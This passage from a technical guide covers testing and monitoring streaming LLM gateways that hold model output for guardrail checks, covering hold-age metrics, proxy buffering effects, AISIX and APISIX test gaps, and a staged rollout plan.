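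The marker should be different in every run so a cached answer from an earlier run can't distort the result. Letters and digits are safest because JSON does not alter them. The model's stream may split the marker across several events, so the tester should search both the raw bytes and the text reassembled from the events. A partial leak also counts, which is one reason to number the tokens.

The marker should appear in different places across a series of runs, including the first held token, the last held token and the boundary between two chunks. In another run, every check passes and the marker should reach the client. If the search does not find the marker in that run, the search is broken and the earlier results are invalid.

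### Confirming that the upstream stopped

A cancellation entry in the gateway's log shows only that the gateway tried to cancel the request. The fake upstream should itself record the last token it sent and when the connection closed. In the first test, it has sent 151 tokens by the deadline and should send no more than about five after that.

The tester should count tokens for several seconds after the error rather than wait for a write to fail. If the gateway stops reading but leaves the connection open, the operating system will keep accepting text. At 150 bytes per event and 50 events per second, a 64 KiB network buffer takes almost nine seconds to fill. During the stall, the fake upstream has nothing to send, so it has to watch for the connection to close.

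The test with the fake upstream shows that the gateway cancels correctly, but the cancellation signal may still get lost on its way to a real model. The operator should repeat the test with the production proxies and inference server in place and check the server's count of generated tokens. With a hosted model, the bill may be the only available evidence of how many tokens were generated.

### Apache APISIX's tests for runaway streams

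Apache APISIX tests its stream limits with a fake upstream that sends up to 10,000 events, which would take about 100 seconds if nothing stopped it. The developers capped the number of events so that a broken limit could not leave the test hanging forever.

One test covers the 500-millisecond limit on duration, and another covers a limit of 2,048 bytes. Each passes if the stream ends in less than five seconds, the client has received something, and the gateway's log contains the message for the right limit. Checking the log matters because a crash could also end the stream early.

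These are useful tests of total duration and total size, but they do not test hold age because no text has to wait for a safety check's verdict. A gateway could pass both and still hold a sentence indefinitely on a route without those limits.

The five-second allowance is also loose. It prevents false failures on slow test machines, but a stream could run for nearly ten times its 500-millisecond limit and still pass. The byte test doesn't cap what the client receives. Each event is about 146 bytes, so a gateway could send roughly 70,000 bytes despite a 2,048-byte limit and still finish in time.

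Neither test checks whether the fake upstream stopped. According to a code comment, the plugin will close the upstream connection, but the test checks only the client and the log. Adding an event counter to the fake upstream would show whether it stopped. With the 500-millisecond limit, the counter should stop at around 50 events.

### What to measure in production

The most important measurement is the hold age at each release. The operator should look at high percentiles together with the number of timeouts, because an enforced budget caps the hold age. With a two-second budget, the 99th percentile can't rise much above two seconds however slow the checks become, so a percentile that settles just below the budget is a warning.

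AISIX does not appear to record hold age, but its metrics are a good model for the rest. According to API7's *Metrics Reference*, the histogram "aisix_guardrail_latency_seconds" records how long each check takes. Its labels give the rule's name and type, whether it checked a request or an answer, the result, and the error type if the check failed. The error type is the same tag that appears in the client's error message, such as "lakera_timeout".

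An operator can use these labels to count timeouts by rule and to separate them from real policy blocks. AISIX also has an unlabeled counter of blocked requests that combines the two. NVIDIA's *Metric Reference* for NeMo Guardrails describes one counter that groups errors by name, such as "TimeoutError", and another that groups blocks by whether they affected input or output. Neither label identifies the responsible rule.

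A gateway with a hold budget should label each timeout with the rule that had not yet cleared the oldest held text. It should also record whether that rule was still checking the text, was waiting for a full chunk, or had passed the text to a client that wasn't reading.

A histogram stores only the number of values in each range. AISIX's default ranges for checks have boundaries at 1 and 2.5 seconds, so checks that took 1.2 and 2.4 seconds are counted in the same range. An operator with a two-second budget should add a boundary at two seconds. API7 warns against comparing percentiles from before and after such a change.

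AISIX records time to first byte in two series. The "upstream" series runs from the start of the successful attempt to the first event from the model, and the "downstream" series runs from the client's request to the first event the gateway sends. The difference between them comes mostly from the rules, unless the gateway had to retry. A query that doesn't select one series mixes both.

Streams that end before the client receives anything are missing from the downstream series. Suppose 950 of 1,000 streams release their first text after one second, and the other 50 time out after two. The downstream series then contains only the 950 one-second waits. Comparing the number of entries in each series shows that streams are missing.

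API7 also describes a counter for clients that disconnect before the response headers arrive, and says a rising rate usually means people are giving up while they wait for the first token. A rising rate is one of the few direct signs that a hold is too long, but the counter misses anyone who leaves after the gateway sends its headers. A gateway that sends headers early should count those later disconnections separately.

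Two more measurements show the effects of the timeouts. The gateway should count the bytes of answer text it discards, excluding the formatting around each token. If no rule rewrites text, the bytes released and discarded should add up to the bytes received, and any difference points to a fault. The operator should also measure the delay between the deadline and the upstream's last token. This figure has to come from the inference server's log because the gateway can time only its own cancel signal.

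AISIX creates most of these series only when their event first occurs. After a restart, a missing timeout series may mean that no timeout has happened yet, so an alert should not treat missing data as a failure. Versions up to 1.4.0 did not count held text that AISIX released unchecked when its buffer was full. Newer versions count it as a bypass with the reason "output_buffer_exceeded". On a route meant to fail closed, a single bypass should trigger an alert.

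### Why monitor mode cannot measure the delay

Operators often try a new rule in monitor mode first, which helps them find false alarms and unreliable services. But in this mode AISIX holds no text and, as API7 explains, runs the checks only after the stream ends.

Monitor mode therefore measures how long the check takes, but not how long the text takes to accumulate. Suppose a rule needs a complete 400-token answer and takes 0.1 seconds to check it. In monitor mode, the histogram shows 0.1 seconds and the tenant starts reading at once. Once the operator switches the rule to blocking, the tenant waits about 8.1 seconds for the first word at 50 tokens per second. The buffer cap does not apply in monitor mode either, so long answers that will fail under blocking still go through.

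API7 recommends comparing the upstream and downstream series to find the delay that output rules add. That comparison works only once a rule is holding text.

A gateway could measure the delay safely with a shadow hold. The gateway sends the text to the client immediately, runs the release algorithm on a copy, and records when the algorithm would have released each part. A shadow hold should let late checks finish so the operator can see how far they exceed the proposed budget. A shadow hold can't show how users will react to the wait or how much extra load their retries will cause.

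### How a proxy can hide the gateway's behavior

A correct gateway can look broken if a proxy between it and the client collects the whole answer before passing it on. In the ten-second control, the client would receive all 500 tokens at the end, and the tester might conclude that the gateway holds complete answers. According to Apache APISIX's *proxy-buffering*, this kind of buffering can delay or break server-sent events.

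API7's *Proxy Buffering* demonstrates the effect with a server that sends three lines, two seconds apart. All three reach the client at 4.0 seconds with buffering on, and at 0.0, 2.0 and 4.0 seconds with it off. The client program prints the time each line arrives, and a tester can run a similar program against the gateway directly and then through the public address. If the two sets of times differ, the cause lies between the gateway and the client.

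A test that reads the whole response before examining it can't detect held output. Apache APISIX has a setting for how often it pushes streamed text to the client, 10 milliseconds by default. Its tests for the setting read the complete answer and then search the gateway's log, so they would pass even if all the text had arrived at once.

Buffering between the model and the gateway is harder to notice. If a proxy collects the model's text before the gateway receives it, the hold clock starts late. The tenant may wait ten seconds while the gateway reports a hold age of 0.1 seconds. The text also arrives in a burst, which may fill the gateway's buffer.

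With nginx, a widely used web server and proxy, the gateway can turn off buffering for one response by adding the header "X-Accel-Buffering: no", unless the operator has configured nginx to ignore it. A newer standard, *Incremental Forwarding of HTTP Messages* (Oku, Pauly and Thomson, 2026), defines an "Incremental" header for requesting that every proxy along the way forward a message as it arrives. Older proxies will ignore this header, so the timing test is still necessary.

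The standard also affects the gateway. Oku and colleagues say a proxy that must see a complete message for security reasons should refuse an incremental request with status 501. For proxies that collect small amounts of data for efficiency, they describe limits on buffer size and holding time. When either limit is reached, the proxy forwards the data. A fail-closed gateway must not forward unchecked text, so an engineer should not reuse such a timer as a hold budget.

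A load balancer can also cut off a response. WSO2 warns that one with a 60-second read timeout will do this even if the gateway allows more time. If streams often end after 60 seconds of silence without an error event, the load balancer is more likely to be the cause than the filter.

### A staged rollout

Lin recommends starting in monitor mode with the narrowest useful scope, then enforcing the rule there, and expanding only after that works as expected. Lin also tells operators to record a rollback trigger in advance but gives no figures. The thresholds below are starting points for a chatbot that gives 15 answers a minute.

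| Stage | Traffic | Continue when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tests | Test system only | Every test passes | Any test fails |
| Shadow hold | One route | At most 0.5% of 3,000 streams would have timed out | More than 0.5% would have timed out |
| Partial enforcement | 10% of users on that route | At most 0.5% of 3,000 streams time out | More than 1% of streams, and at least five, time out in an hour |
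| Full enforcement | The whole route, then others | Results stay steady through a busy week | As above |

If the route carries all the chatbot's traffic, a 10% share gives about 2,160 streams a day, so collecting 3,000 takes about a day and a half. A 1% share would take about two weeks. Each stage should include a busy period, because slow checks tend to occur in clusters. The minimum of five timeouts prevents one bad stream from ending a small trial.

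The gateway should assign users rather than individual requests to the trial, so that a retry gets the same treatment. The remaining 90% are a comparison group for time to first byte and how many people leave early. A clear rise in early departures is another reason to go back, even if few streams time out.

Whatever the percentages, the rollout should stop immediately if withheld text reaches a client or if an upstream keeps generating after the gateway cancels.

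The operator also has to decide in advance what rolling back means for each route. For general housing advice, it could mean returning to the previous filter. For answers that draw on staff documents, the previous setup may have released text before checking it, which is worse than a timeout. On that route, it is safer to turn off streaming and check complete answers, or to close the route until the fault is fixed. Streams already in progress keep the rules they started with, so if there is a leak, the gateway may have to end them too.

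Lin advises rerunning the tests whenever the gateway, the model route, the checking service or the policy changes. A faster model can leave too little time between chunks, and a software update can change what happens when a check fails, as AISIX version 0.11.0 did.
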